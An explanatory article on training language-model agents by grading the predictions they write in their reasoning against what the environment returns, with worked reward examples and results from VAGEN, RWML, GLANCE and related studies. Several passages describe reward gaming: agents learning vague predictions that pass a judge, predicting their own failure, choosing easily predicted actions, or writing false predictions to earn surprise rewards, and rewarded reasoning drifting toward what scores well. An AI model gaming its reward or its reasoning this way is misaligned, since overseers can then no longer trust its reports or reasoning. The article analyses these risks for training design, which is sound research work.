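# Grading the predictions a model states in its reasoning against what the environment shows

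## What it means to grade a stated prediction

Many language models now work as agents. They run commands, call tools or reply to users over many steps, and read the result of each step before choosing the next. Before acting, the model usually writes some text, which often includes a prediction of what will happen. Grading that prediction means scoring how well it matches what the environment then shows. A developer can use the score just to measure the model, or also to train it to predict better.

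A coding agent fixing a bug reads the code, edits one function, writes "I expect 38 of 40 tests to pass", and runs the tests. Thirty-five pass. The patch is mostly fine, but the agent predicted three more passes than it got. Comparing the prediction with the result shows that the agent misjudged either the code or its own edit, which the test result alone would not show.

### Reinforcement learning on text

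In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a situation, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and finds itself in a new situation. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and one complete run from start to finish is a rollout. Training makes the actions that led to high total reward more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) stresses that no one tells the agent the correct action. The agent gets only the reward, which may arrive long after the decision that mattered.

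With a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. At each step the model receives an observation and some recent history, writes a thought, and emits an action. The environment then returns the next observation, and the run ends with a reward for task success. For the coding agent, observations are file contents and test output, and actions are edits and commands. The thought, also called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer or action. It may not describe what produced the action, and Bista warns against treating such text as a guarantee of reasoning.

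An algorithm then has to turn rewards into changes in the model's weights. Most of the studies that grade predictions use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples several attempts at the same problem (64 per question in DeepSeekMath), scores each one, and uses the group's own average as the expectation:

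advantage of an attempt = (its reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. To prevent abrupt changes, a clip limits how much one update can gain by shifting a token's probability, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy. Bista gives an example of four attempts with rewards 1, 0, 0.5 and 1. Their advantages are about +0.91, −1.51, −0.30 and +0.91, so the answer with a reward of 0.5 becomes slightly less likely because it scored below the group's average. Comparing attempts at the same problem also accounts for difficulty, since a reward of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard theorem and poor on easy arithmetic.

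GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others in its group, so it tends to need many samples per prompt, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the learning signal weakens, a problem that *RePO* (2025) finds especially on tasks that are too easy or too hard. The method still spread, helped by DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. One researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) thought that almost all of that year's reinforcement learning on language models might have taken inspiration from R1. Some work still uses PPO with its second network, such as *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trains agents that see images.

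In the basic version of GRPO, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training pushes the probabilities of the edit, the test command and the reasoning trace in the same direction. A reward that depends only on test results therefore trains the trace too, but without regard to its content. Once the reward depends on a sentence in the trace, the content of that sentence affects the training.

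### What a model can predict

"I expect 38 of 40 tests to pass" is a prediction of the next observation. A world model is a system that makes such predictions from the history so far and a chosen action. The observation can be almost anything a computer can return. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) covers seven domains, including web pages, phone screens, terminals and code editing. In one case, the model has to reason through memory allocation and array dimensions to predict that a Python script will run out of memory and crash. The outcome of this kind of prediction arrives immediately, and usually in detail.

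A model can also predict its own success, such as "there is an 80% chance that this patch fixes the bug". Such a prediction is naturally stated as a probability, and the outcome may depend on something the agent never sees, such as hidden tests. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports such estimates for 100 software tasks. After one agent wrote a patch, a second agent running on the same model read the patch and the surrounding code, without seeing the test results, and estimated the chance of success.

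| Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

A copy of the first agent made these judgments, without the first agent's memory of doing the work. Still, the gaps are large and all in the same direction.

The remaining kind of prediction is about an event in the world whose outcome is settled later, such as whether the maintainers will merge a change within a month or who will win an election. The agent usually has little influence over the outcome, which may not be known until long after the rollout ends. A trainer has to wait for it or ask about events that have already happened but that the model has not read about.

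These kinds of prediction can overlap. A test count is both the next observation and a measure of how well the agent did, and so is the score in the experiment closest to the coding example. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had a coding agent write algorithms that find short patterns in DNA. Before each evaluation, the agent had to state the range in which it expected its score to fall. Across the five versions of the set-up that included this step, the share of scores that fell inside the predicted range varied from 32% to 61%. In four of the five, the misses were mostly too optimistic, with the real score below the range. The agent's predictions did not improve over the course of a run, even though it could see its past ones.

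When Smith removed the prediction step, the agent's best scores averaged 0.848, compared with 0.803 for the full procedure. With ten runs per version, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of 0.063 or more, so this difference is not evidence that predicting does harm. The result does count against the idea that writing down an expectation helps by itself, though it comes from one model on one task. Smith also did not train the model on its predictions, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when good predictions are rewarded.

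### What a trainer can reward

When 35 of the coding agent's 40 tests pass, a trainer could reward the final result. This task reward is 0.875 if it is the share of tests passed, or 0 if only a complete fix counts. Bista points out that the share of tests passed carries more information than a bare pass or fail, and that a model can game it if the tests are incomplete. Neither version identifies which part of the agent's work broke the other five tests.

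The trainer could instead reward a reader's opinion of the reasoning, with a person or another model grading the trace for clarity and good sense. The coding agent might score well because it wrote down a definite expectation and then checked it. A reader can judge qualities that no test measures. The known problems are that readers can prefer a fluent explanation that is wrong, and that models trained on their opinions can learn to write at length.

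Now suppose the trace also contains the sentence "the loop skips the last element of the list". That is true or false of the code as it stands, whatever the tests show later. Rewarding the sentence for being true means rewarding a correct step, which is usually called process supervision. *DeepSeekMath* tests a version in which a separately trained model scores each step of a solution and each token gets credit for the steps from that point on. This worked better than rewarding final answers alone. But the scoring depends on step labels, and good ones are hard to get. *DeepSeekMath* estimates that roughly 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong, even though trained annotators made them.

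Finally, the trainer could reward the match between the prediction, 38, and the outcome, 35. The matcher is the procedure that compares them, and the prediction reward is the part of the reward that depends on the matcher's score. The agent gets 0 if the matcher requires an exact match, 1 if it allows an error of five tests, and 0.925 if it subtracts the error, as a share of all 40 tests, from 1. None of these scores depends on whether 35 is a good result. An agent that broke the code so that every test failed, and wrote "I expect 0 of 40 tests to pass", would get 1 from all three matchers.

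An invented group of four attempts at the same bug shows what this does under GRPO. The task reward is the share of tests passed, and the prediction reward is 1 if the prediction is within one test of the outcome and 0 otherwise. The last column is the task reward plus a tenth of the prediction reward.

| Attempt | Predicted | Passed | Advantage, task reward only | Advantage, prediction reward only | Advantage, task + 0.1 × prediction |
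|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 35 | 0 | −1 | −0.78 |
| B | 38 | 40 | +1.41 | −1 | +1.18 |
| C | 36 | 35 | 0 | +1 | +0.78 |
| D | 30 | 30 | −1.41 | +1 | −1.18 |

With the prediction reward alone, training pushes the model away from the perfect patch (B) and towards the worst one (D). In the mixture, the task reward still determines which patches rank highest and lowest, and the prediction reward separates A from C, which the task reward scores the same. But if the two rewards are weighted equally, B falls below the group average again and D rises above it. Smith expected this kind of problem, without testing for it, because grading the agent's predictions would create a second target with no guaranteed link to the quality of the code.

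### Origins, appeal and worry

One of the idea's two ancestors is the learned model of the environment in reinforcement learning, which *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) traces back to work by Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018. *False Prophets* (2026) explains that they split the agent into a large network, which learned a compressed picture of the environment and how it changes, and a small controller, which learned to act with the network's help. Such a model is useful for planning because it can predict the effect of an action without anyone taking it. Its predictions did not have to be in words, but those of language agents are, because their observations are text.

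The other idea behind prediction rewards is the step-level reward for language models, as in the work that produced PRM800K. Both score something partway through a run, but a prediction reward gets its label from the environment instead of an annotator. Combining the two ideas is fairly new. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), most text world models still predict the next state directly from a state and an action, without reasoning first, and rewarding predictions that a model reaches by reasoning is largely unexplored.

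Grading predictions is attractive because task rewards are sparse and take experts to design, the problem that *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) starts from. A household task of thirty steps yields one task reward at the end but up to thirty observations, each of which can grade a prediction. The environment produces these observations anyway, so the labels take little extra work. The grades are also objective, since a test runner, for example, reports the same result however confident or elegant the trace was.

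That last advantage is strongest when the outcome is a number. If the outcome is a web page or a customer's reply, another model usually has to decide whether the predicted text and the real text mean the same thing. Wang and colleagues use a language model as the judge, while *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* measures similarity with an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors. The grade therefore still depends partly on opinion, but the opinion is about whether two texts agree, not whether the reasoning was good.

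A prediction reward can affect what a model writes in its reasoning. People who oversee agents read that reasoning to find out what a model is doing, and a model rewarded for what it writes there may learn to write what scores well. The size of this effect depends partly on where the model makes the prediction. Wang and colleagues have the model write it inside the thinking text, before the action. *Role-Agent* (2026) asks for it in a separate prompt after the model has chosen the action, and *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* trains the model on prediction separately, before any training on the task.

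## Grading predictions while the agent acts

VAGEN (Wang et al., October 2025) trains Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that reads both images and text, to write a prediction in its reasoning before it acts. The model sees its surroundings only in images, so it can misread the current situation as well as mispredict the next one. The training grades both its description of the current situation and its prediction.

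The five tasks are short. In Sokoban, the agent has three turns, of up to three moves each, to push a box onto a target in a small walled grid. It can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a four-by-four grid to a goal without falling into a hole. In the other three, it walks to a named object in simulated rooms (Navigation), moves objects with a robot arm (PrimitiveSkill), and writes drawing code that reproduces an image (SVG Reconstruction). VAGEN does not grade predictions in SVG Reconstruction, because nothing there changes in response to the agent's moves and so there is no next state to predict.

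### What the model writes and how the matcher reads it

In each turn, the model fills in three labelled fields inside its thinking text: an observation of where things are, its reasoning about what to do, and a prediction of the state after its moves. It then writes the moves in a fourth field. The environment carries them out and returns a new picture, which the model uses to write its next observation.

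Every environment is a simulation, so its code holds the true state. Wang and colleagues turn that state into text, such as "box0 is at the same row and to the left of the player". For Navigation the text lists objects with their directions and distances, and for the robot arm it gives coordinates. The matcher compares the observation with the state before the moves, and the prediction with the state after them.

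The first matcher they tried was CLIP, a model that scores how well a piece of text fits an image. CLIP could have worked from the pictures alone, but it was not sensitive enough to fine spatial detail. This detail matters in Sokoban, where a box one cell to the left of the target is a different situation from a box one cell to the right.

They replaced it with a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, acting as a judge. In the simpler version, the judge reads the true state and the agent's sentence and answers yes or no. In the other version, the judge only extracts the facts from the sentence, and a program compares them with the true ones using an F1 score. F1 combines precision (the share of stated facts that are right) with recall (the share of true facts that the sentence states):

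F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the true state has three facts and the agent states two, one of them correctly, precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.4. This version gives partial credit and depends less on the judge's opinion. Wang and colleagues developed it as one of their remedies after some agents learned generic predictions that passed the yes-or-no judge.

The yes-or-no judge follows different rules in each task. For the robot arm, coordinates count as right if they are within 10 units of the truth. For Sokoban, the sentence has to relate two objects to each other, so "the player is on the left side" fails, but one correct relation can be enough. Navigation has the strictest rules about wording. The prediction must contain a direction such as "left" or "ahead", and phrases like "closer to" and "in front of" do not qualify. Under these rules, all three example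 predictions in the agent's own instructions would score zero: "I will be infront of the garbage", "I will be closer to the garbage" and "I will reach the garbage".

Coordinates would be easier to grade than sentences, but requiring them can make the agent perform worse. Without any grading, agents solved 61% of Sokoban puzzles when they described the puzzle in ordinary language and 28% when they had to write out positions in a structured form. With the robot arm, where the prompt already lists the objects' coordinates, agents did slightly better using the structured form (94% against 91%).

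A matcher could also ignore wording and test whether the prediction would lead to the right decision. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey, describes one such reward, BehR, for models trained only to predict. BehR compares how likely a fixed reference agent is to choose the recorded next action after reading the true state and after reading the predicted one. A mistake that doesn't change that probability is not penalized. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, the reward is −|ln 0.6 − ln 0.3|, or about −0.69.

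### The reward for one turn

Wang and colleagues add the two scores to the other rewards for the turn:

turn reward = 0.5 × observation score + 0.5 × prediction score + format reward + task reward

Each score is between 0 and 1. The format reward is 0.5 for filling in the fields correctly. In Sokoban, the task reward is 10 for solving the puzzle, plus 1 for each box pushed onto a target, minus 0.1 for each step that leaves the puzzle unsolved.

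Suppose the player is in the top left corner of the open floor. The box is one row down and one column to the right, and the target is two columns to the right of the box, in the same row. The agent writes that the box is below and to the right of the player and that the target is to the right of the box. Both statements are true. It plans to step down behind the box and push it right, and it predicts that the box will be on the target. But it has misjudged the distance and writes only "Down, Right", so the box stops one cell short.

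The table compares this turn with two alternatives, counting the 0.1 penalty once per turn.

| Moves | Prediction | Observation | Prediction reward | Format | Task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down, Right | Box on the target (false) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Down, Right | Box left of the target (true) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 1.4 |
| Down, Right, Right | Box on the target (true) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 11 | 12.5 |

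Solving the puzzle earns far more reward than describing it well. A run that fails after three turns of perfect descriptions and predictions earns 4.2, while one that solves the puzzle in its second turn earns up to 13.9. But the agent also has a small incentive to delay. If it solves the same puzzle one turn later, it can earn 15.3, because the extra turn adds up to 1.5 for the description and prediction and subtracts 0.1. Discounting later rewards would reduce this incentive.

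### Credit for turns, then for tokens

These rewards only help if training connects them with the right text. VAGEN uses PPO, whose second network, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the usual way to turn those estimates into advantages, works backwards through the run one token at a time. In the basic version of VAGEN, the run's whole reward arrives at its last token. A false prediction in the first turn would then lower the agent's reward by 0.5 two turns later, as part of a total that also reflects everything else that happened.

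Wang and colleagues therefore do the calculation twice, a method they call Bi-Level GAE. The first pass treats each turn as a single step:

error of a turn = its reward + γ × the critic's estimate in the next turn − the critic's estimate in this turn

advantage of a turn = its error + γ × λ × the advantage of the next turn

The critic makes each estimate after the turn's text is complete but before the reward arrives. The discount γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and λ sets how much of the later turns' advantage is added to the advantage of earlier turns. After the last turn, the estimate of future reward is zero.

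The second pass runs inside each turn. It assigns the turn's advantage to the last token of the turn's text, then carries it back through the moves, the prediction, the reasoning and the observation. The only new reward in this pass is a small penalty for drifting from the reference model.

In the Sokoban example, suppose the critic's estimate is 6 in this turn and 5 in the next, γ is 1, and the next turn's advantage is zero. This turn's advantage is then 0.9 + 5 − 6 = −0.1 with the false prediction and +0.4 with the true one. Training therefore makes the same moves less likely in the first case and more likely in the second.

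When predictions are graded while the agent acts, the prediction reward also trains the agent's choice of actions. The agent can increase this reward by predicting better or by choosing actions whose results are easier to predict. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* avoids this by training prediction in a separate stage.

### Results on the five tasks

The overall score is the average of the success rates on four tasks and an image-similarity score on the drawing task.

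| Version of the 3-billion-parameter model | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.21 |
| Trained to act without thinking text | 0.28 |
| Trained with free thinking | 0.67 |
| Trained with observation and reasoning fields | 0.56 |
| Trained with reasoning and prediction fields | 0.68 |
| Trained with all three fields | 0.76 |
| All three fields, with graded text and Bi-Level GAE | 0.82 |

For comparison, Wang and colleagues measured 0.75 for GPT-5, which had no training on these tasks.

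Most of the improvement came before anyone graded a prediction. The version that scored 0.76 got rewards only for the task and the format, so it was not penalized for false predictions. More than half of its lead over free thinking came from the robot arm, where success on a drawer task rose from 0 to 0.88. Thinking did not help everywhere, though. In Sokoban, the model trained to act without thinking scored 0.57, the same as the model that used free thinking.

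The training algorithm also mattered a lot. With the same three fields, GRPO scored 0.54 and a version of PPO that gives every token in a turn the same advantage scored 0.55. Wang and colleagues think GRPO would need too many samples because the runs differ so much. GRPO still had the best Navigation score of any method they trained, 0.85.

The last step, from 0.76 to 0.82, changes both the grading and the credit assignment. Sokoban accounts for 60% of that gain, rising from 0.61 to 0.79. The other tasks improved by 0.01 to 0.06, and the drawing task's gain of 0.01 did not come from graded text.

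A later experiment in *WHAT YOU THINK IS WHAT YOU SEE* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate the effects of the two changes by testing VAGEN with Bi-Level GAE but without the scores for observations and predictions.

| Version of VAGEN | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three fields, ordinary GAE, no grading | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Bi-Level GAE, no grading | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
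| Bi-Level GAE, with grading | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

In these results, the new credit assignment, Bi-Level GAE, has almost no effect by itself, and grading adds 0.16 in Sokoban and 0.02 in the other two tasks. Wang and colleagues also tested each change alone. They describe the gains from Bi-Level GAE as significant but inconsistent, and those from grading as consistent but limited by the coarse credit assignment. These findings fit the idea that grading needs turn-level credit to have its full effect.

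The Sokoban gain also depends on the model. The full method raised success from 0.63 to 0.92 with a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, but only from 0.36 to 0.39 with InternVL3-2B, a smaller model from another family. The sizes of these effects call for caution because Wang and colleagues report 0.57 for free thinking in Sokoban in their main results and 0.43 in a later comparison of what appears to be the same set-up. The difference of 0.14 is almost as large as the 0.16 gain from grading.

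Even if the 0.16 gain is real, it comes from runs that reward accurate observations and accurate predictions together, with equal weight. Because the agent sees the game only in pictures, most of the gain may come from learning to recognize where the box is now.

### When success makes the prediction correct

Under the judge's instructions for Sokoban, any prediction counts as right if the box is on the target after the moves. In the winning turn of the worked example, the agent could have predicted that the box would end up left of the target and still received its 0.5. FrozenLake has the same rule for a player who has reached the goal.

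In those turns, part of the prediction reward is a second reward for success. It adds only 0.5 to a reward of at least 10, so it is unlikely to explain the improvement in Sokoban. The bigger problem is for using the prediction score as a measurement, because an agent that solves more puzzles will score higher even if its foresight hasn't improved.

Two of the judge's prompts mix prediction and progress in other ways. In FrozenLake, Wang and colleagues have the judge accept a prediction if the direction of movement matches the direction the player needs to go. In Navigation, the judge considers whether the prediction would lead to successful navigation. Under both rules, the judge is partly grading the plan. The robot-arm prompt separates prediction from progress best of the four, since the judge checks only whether the objects ended up where the agent said they would.

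### Multiplying instead of adding

VAGEN's sum lets a failed run earn something for good predictions. *Role-Agent*, which trains agents that read text, rules this out by multiplying:

reward = task reward × (1 + prediction reward)

The agent gets no bonus for good predictions when the task reward is zero. It also gets no bonus when it succeeds after predicting badly, which is meant to reduce the credit for lucky actions. The matcher scores predictions without a judge, by measuring how much of the predicted text matches the real text in order. This is workable because the states in these environments are short and follow templates.

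Multiplication gives this protection only when failure earns exactly zero. In the coding example from the first section, the task reward was the share of tests passed and the prediction reward was 0 or 1. Multiplying gives attempt C 1.75, D 1.5, B 1.0 and A 0.875. B, the perfect patch, ranks below D, the worst one, because the agent predicted 38 passes for B instead of 40. For a task with partial credit, a sum with a small weight on prediction is safer.

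*Role-Agent* also assigns credit differently from VAGEN. It compares the actions that agents took when they faced the same state in different attempts, a method it takes from GiGPO. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it completed 90.9% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, compared with 86.7% for GiGPO. But *Role-Agent* also retrains the agent on tasks similar to those it failed, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of the prediction reward.

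### Predicting the result of an expensive test

In the tasks so far, the agent can find out what an action does with little effort. A chemist has more reason to predict first, because testing a molecule means making it. *WMLLM* (Li, Ran and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of search with an agent that designs molecules and is limited to 3,000 evaluations. Before each evaluation, the agent must write down the values it expects for the overall score and for five properties, including how easy the molecule is to make. The evaluator returns the actual values, and the agent writes a sentence comparing them with its prediction before it proposes the next molecule.

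Both sides of the comparison are numbers, so the matcher can be a distance. The reward for one candidate is

0.8 × evaluator's score + 0.2 × (1 − prediction error)

and the reward for the whole run is that of its best candidate. GRPO then compares eight runs that started from the same information.

Taking the maximum suits a search, where one excellent molecule is enough. It is a weak test of prediction, because only one candidate counts and the agent can misjudge all the others without losing reward. It can also base the run's reward on a worse molecule. With all values on a scale from 0 to 1, a molecule that scores 0.80 with a prediction accuracy of 0.50 earns 0.74, while one that scores 0.75 with an accuracy of 0.95 earns 0.79.

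Li, Ran and colleagues report the score of the best molecule for several versions, averaged over five runs:

| Version | Best molecule |
|---|---|
| Agent with tools, no predictions | 4.071 ± 0.106 |
| Agent with tools, must predict, no training | 4.329 ± 0.092 |
| Must predict, trained with the reward above | 4.385 ± 0.130 |

Requiring a prediction accounts for most of the improvement. Training adds 0.056, which is less than the spread between runs, and it rewards good molecules and good predictions together. The comparison therefore supports asking this agent for predictions, but does not show whether rewarding them helps.

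Asking for a prediction does not always help, either. Smith's coding agent, from the first section, did no better when it had to state an expected score. Without tools and repeated attempts, the same request helped one of the models in *WMLLM* slightly (from 4.088 to 4.150) and slightly hurt another (from 3.966 to 3.935). Perhaps asking helps only if the agent can see its errors and try again, although Smith's agent could do both.

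The trained agent beat a version without predictions on each of three mathematical search problems and on ALFWorld, where its success rate was 43.6%, against 30.0% for the other version. The version without predictions was again neither asked for predictions nor rewarded for their accuracy.

### Rewarding surprise

A reward for accurate predictions can favour dull actions whose outcomes are easy to predict. In Sokoban, the easiest to predict is walking into a wall, because nothing moves. This is an inference from how the reward works, and the task reward counteracts it. Two later methods built on VAGEN also discourage such actions.

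In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the predictions and also ask the model which action would explain the change between the last two states. The model scores every possible action as an explanation. The extra reward is the score of the action it took minus the highest score among the others, with the difference divided by the range of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, a step down that clearly moved the player might score 9 when the best alternative scores 3, which gives a reward of 0.6. If the player bumps into a wall, several actions explain the unchanged state equally well, so the reward is about zero.

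Liu and colleagues show the model only its own descriptions of the two states, without the history of actions, to stop it from copying the answer. But both the descriptions and the scores come from the model being trained, so this grade depends less on the environment than a count of passed tests does.

Li, Hou and colleagues, whose experiment helped separate VAGEN's two changes, go further and reward the agent for being surprised. The idea comes from curiosity methods, which their paper traces to Schmidhuber in 1991. Usually, a separate network learns to predict the next observation, and the agent's reward is the network's error, so the agent goes where the network predicts badly. As the network learns from the new data, the reward there fades and the agent moves on.

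The GLANCE method uses the agent's own written prediction instead. A small network translates the model's internal vector at the end of the prediction into the space of image features. A slowly updated copy of the model's vision encoder turns the actual next image into a second vector. The error is the squared distance between the translated vector and the second vector after both are scaled to length 1. It is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles. The agent receives this error as a reward, with a weight of 0.1 in most tasks and 0.3 in Navigation.

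GLANCE rewards surprise where VAGEN rewards accuracy, but its full version also keeps VAGEN's judge. One prediction can earn both rewards because the judge checks a few spatial relations in the text, while the surprise reward depends on the error across the whole picture. The agent gains most from the two rewards when the relations it states are true and the picture is still hard to predict.

All four combinations exist for three of the tasks, each with Bi-Level GAE:

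| Reward in addition to task and format | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Surprise | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

In Sokoban, accuracy adds much more than surprise. Surprise adds at most 0.04 by itself and 0.06 in every task when the judge is also used. An exception is that surprise without the judge reached 0.74 in Sokoban with ordinary GAE, compared with 0.67 with Bi-Level GAE. Either Bi-Level GAE does harm when rewards are sparse, as Wang and colleagues also suspected, or differences of this size are partly noise.

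The small translating network learned so quickly that its error, and with it the surprise reward, almost disappeared. Li, Hou and colleagues reset the network to random weights whenever the error stopped changing, and success rates rose after the resets. They also found that giving surprise a weight of 0.5 distracted the agent from its task. Their environments are mostly predictable in principle. For example, FrozenLake normally makes the player slip sideways at random, but it doesn't in these experiments, although the agent's instructions still warn that it might. In an environment with real randomness, an agent could keep earning the surprise reward from events that no one can predict.

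A more basic problem with rewarding a model for errors in its own predictions is that it can earn the reward either by finding a surprising situation or by writing a bad prediction. In the full version of GLANCE, the judge subtracts up to 0.5 for a false statement, but without the judge, nothing in the reward favours a true prediction over a false one.

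## Training prediction separately from action

A trainer can show the model an action from a finished run and ask it only to predict what happened next, so that it can't earn prediction rewards by choosing actions with obvious results. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* does this in a separate training stage called RWML.

### From old runs to prediction exercises

The researchers tried RWML in two environments. In ALFWorld, the simulated household, an agent might go to a countertop and get back a list of the objects on it. In τ²-Bench, the agent handles customer service for a shop, an airline or a phone company. Each action is either a message to a simulated customer or a call to a software tool.

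For ALFWorld, the model Qwen2.5-7B first attempted 2,048 tasks three times each. A program then split these runs into about 21,000 training examples, each containing the history so far, the model's action and the resulting observation. No one had to check whether the runs had succeeded.

Many of these examples are so easy to predict that a model learns little from them. To find the easy ones, the researchers fine-tuned a helper model on a tenth of the data and had it predict each of the remaining observations ten times. An example counted as easy if at least one of the ten predictions came very close. About 30% of the examples were easy by this test, and the researchers kept one in ten of those.

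In training, the model reads the history and the action, reasons in text, and writes the observation it expects. An embedding model turns the predicted and the real observation into vectors, and the matcher computes

distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two vectors

The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. On ALFWorld, a prediction earns 1 if the distance is below 0.2 and 0 otherwise.

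GRPO then compares eight predictions for the same example and reinforces the ones that earn the reward, along with the reasoning that led to them. The action is part of the prompt, so this update doesn't reinforce or penalise it.

The model often can't know the exact answer. In one example, it has to find a knife, and the action is to go to a countertop it has not seen. The trained model predicted a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The countertop held twelve objects, including butter knives, forks and a spoon, but no bowl. The model can learn from such cases which objects countertops usually hold.

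For τ²-Bench, the researchers started from a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, and changed the matcher. Customers are hard to predict, so the threshold for their replies is 0.4. Tool replies are usually structured data, where a missing field can matter a lot but barely change the vector, so the matcher scores them by how much of the text matches in order, rounded to steps of 0.2. The model predicts only the names and types of the fields, so it doesn't have to guess values such as a customer's phone number.

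After this stage, the same model goes through ordinary reinforcement learning on task success.

### Effects on the task

The table gives the percentage of tasks that each version completed, averaged over three runs for most versions.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Same data, reward for format only | 15.1 | 32.2 |
| Supervised next-state training | 2.8 | 27.9 |
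| RWML | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Task training only | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Supervised next-state training, then task training | 80.4 | 40.3 |
| RWML, then task training | 87.9 | 43.7 |

On τ²-Bench, learning to predict helped about as much as training on the task. In the benchmark's official set-up, where GPT-4.1 simulates the customer and runs can be longer, RWML alone reached 45.3%, compared with 38.0% for task training alone. Adding task training after RWML raised the score only to 46.0%. On ALFWorld, task training mattered far more, but starting with RWML still added 6.9 points. The gain was larger on unfamiliar tasks (79.2% to 90.1%) than on familiar ones (82.1% to 86.7%).

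The format-only control had the same data and amount of training as RWML, but its reward only checked that the output was well formed. It gained 2.1 points on ALFWorld and 0.3 on τ²-Bench, so nearly all of RWML's improvement before task training comes from rewarding the content of the predictions. The control did not go on to task training, so the evidence that prediction also explains the final 87.9% is weaker. However, the supervised version saw the same examples and ended up no better than task training alone.

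That version learned to reproduce each real observation word for word. It did worse on ALFWorld than the untrained model, but it differs from RWML in two ways. Recorded runs contain no correct reasoning about the next observation, so the supervised model also trained with its thinking text left empty.

*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* introduces PaW, a method that also trains the model on the words of the next observation without any reasoning, but does so during task training. With the standard loss, ALFWorld success fell from 70.0% to 68.5%. This loss produces the largest updates on the words to which the model gives the lowest probability, and in these environments those include product names, ID numbers and random strings.

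PaW's replacement loss trains the model toward a word with a strength proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gave that word. For p = 0.01, the strength is about 0.01, compared with 0.99 under the standard loss. The replacement loss also skips words that already have a probability above 0.2. Success rose to 77.9% with this loss. Pairing actions with the wrong observations yielded only 72.2%, so most of the gain depends on learning what each action does. Word-for-word training can evidently help, even without reasoning, if it doesn't force the model to learn unpredictable details.

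RWML also reduced the model's general knowledge less than supervised training did. On MMLU-Redux, a broad knowledge test, the ALFWorld model's score fell from 77.3 to 74.9 after RWML and to 67.2 after supervised training. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, its score fell from 32.8 to 28.8 after RWML and to 25.3 after supervised training. The τ²-Bench model lost little with either method.

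Models trained with RWML wasted fewer actions, although the reward did not target this. On ALFWorld, the share of actions that were invalid or inefficient fell from 59% to 39%. On τ²-Bench, the share of tool calls with invented names or wrong arguments fell from 25% to 9%. This is plausible, since a model that can predict an error message may be less likely to trigger it.

How much RWML helps depends on the model, however. On τ²-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B gained little from it, while Qwen3-8B and a 30-billion-parameter model improved substantially. In Terminal-Bench, a harder coding environment, RWML lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of faulty tool calls from 42% to 32%. But knowing what a command will return is of limited use to a model that can't write the code, and Qwen3-8B still completed only 5.6% of the tasks, up from 3.1%.

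### The choice of matcher

The researchers also replaced the matcher with a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, used as a judge. In one version the judge output yes or no, and in the other it output a score between 0 and 1.

| Matcher | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding threshold (with text overlap for tools) | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Yes-or-no judge | 14.5 | 31.3 |
| Graded judge | 3.6 | 33.7 |
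| No training | 13.0 | 31.9 |

With either judge, most or all of the benefit disappeared. On ALFWorld, the model did much worse after training with the graded judge than with no training.

The paper's appendix includes a response with a prediction that the judge wrongly gave full marks. The agent was looking for a tomato and chose to go to a countertop. The model predicted that the next observation would describe what was on the countertop or indicate whether there was anything special about it. The actual observation was a long list that included an apple, bread, knives and a potato.

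Such a prediction is nearly always true when the agent goes to a countertop, but it doesn't describe what is there. It already violated the judge's instructions, which required the prediction to include all the important information in the real observation, so a stricter prompt might not have helped much. The ALFWorld judge in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) has an extra rule against predicting events the action would not cause, but a model that predicts almost nothing would still pass it.

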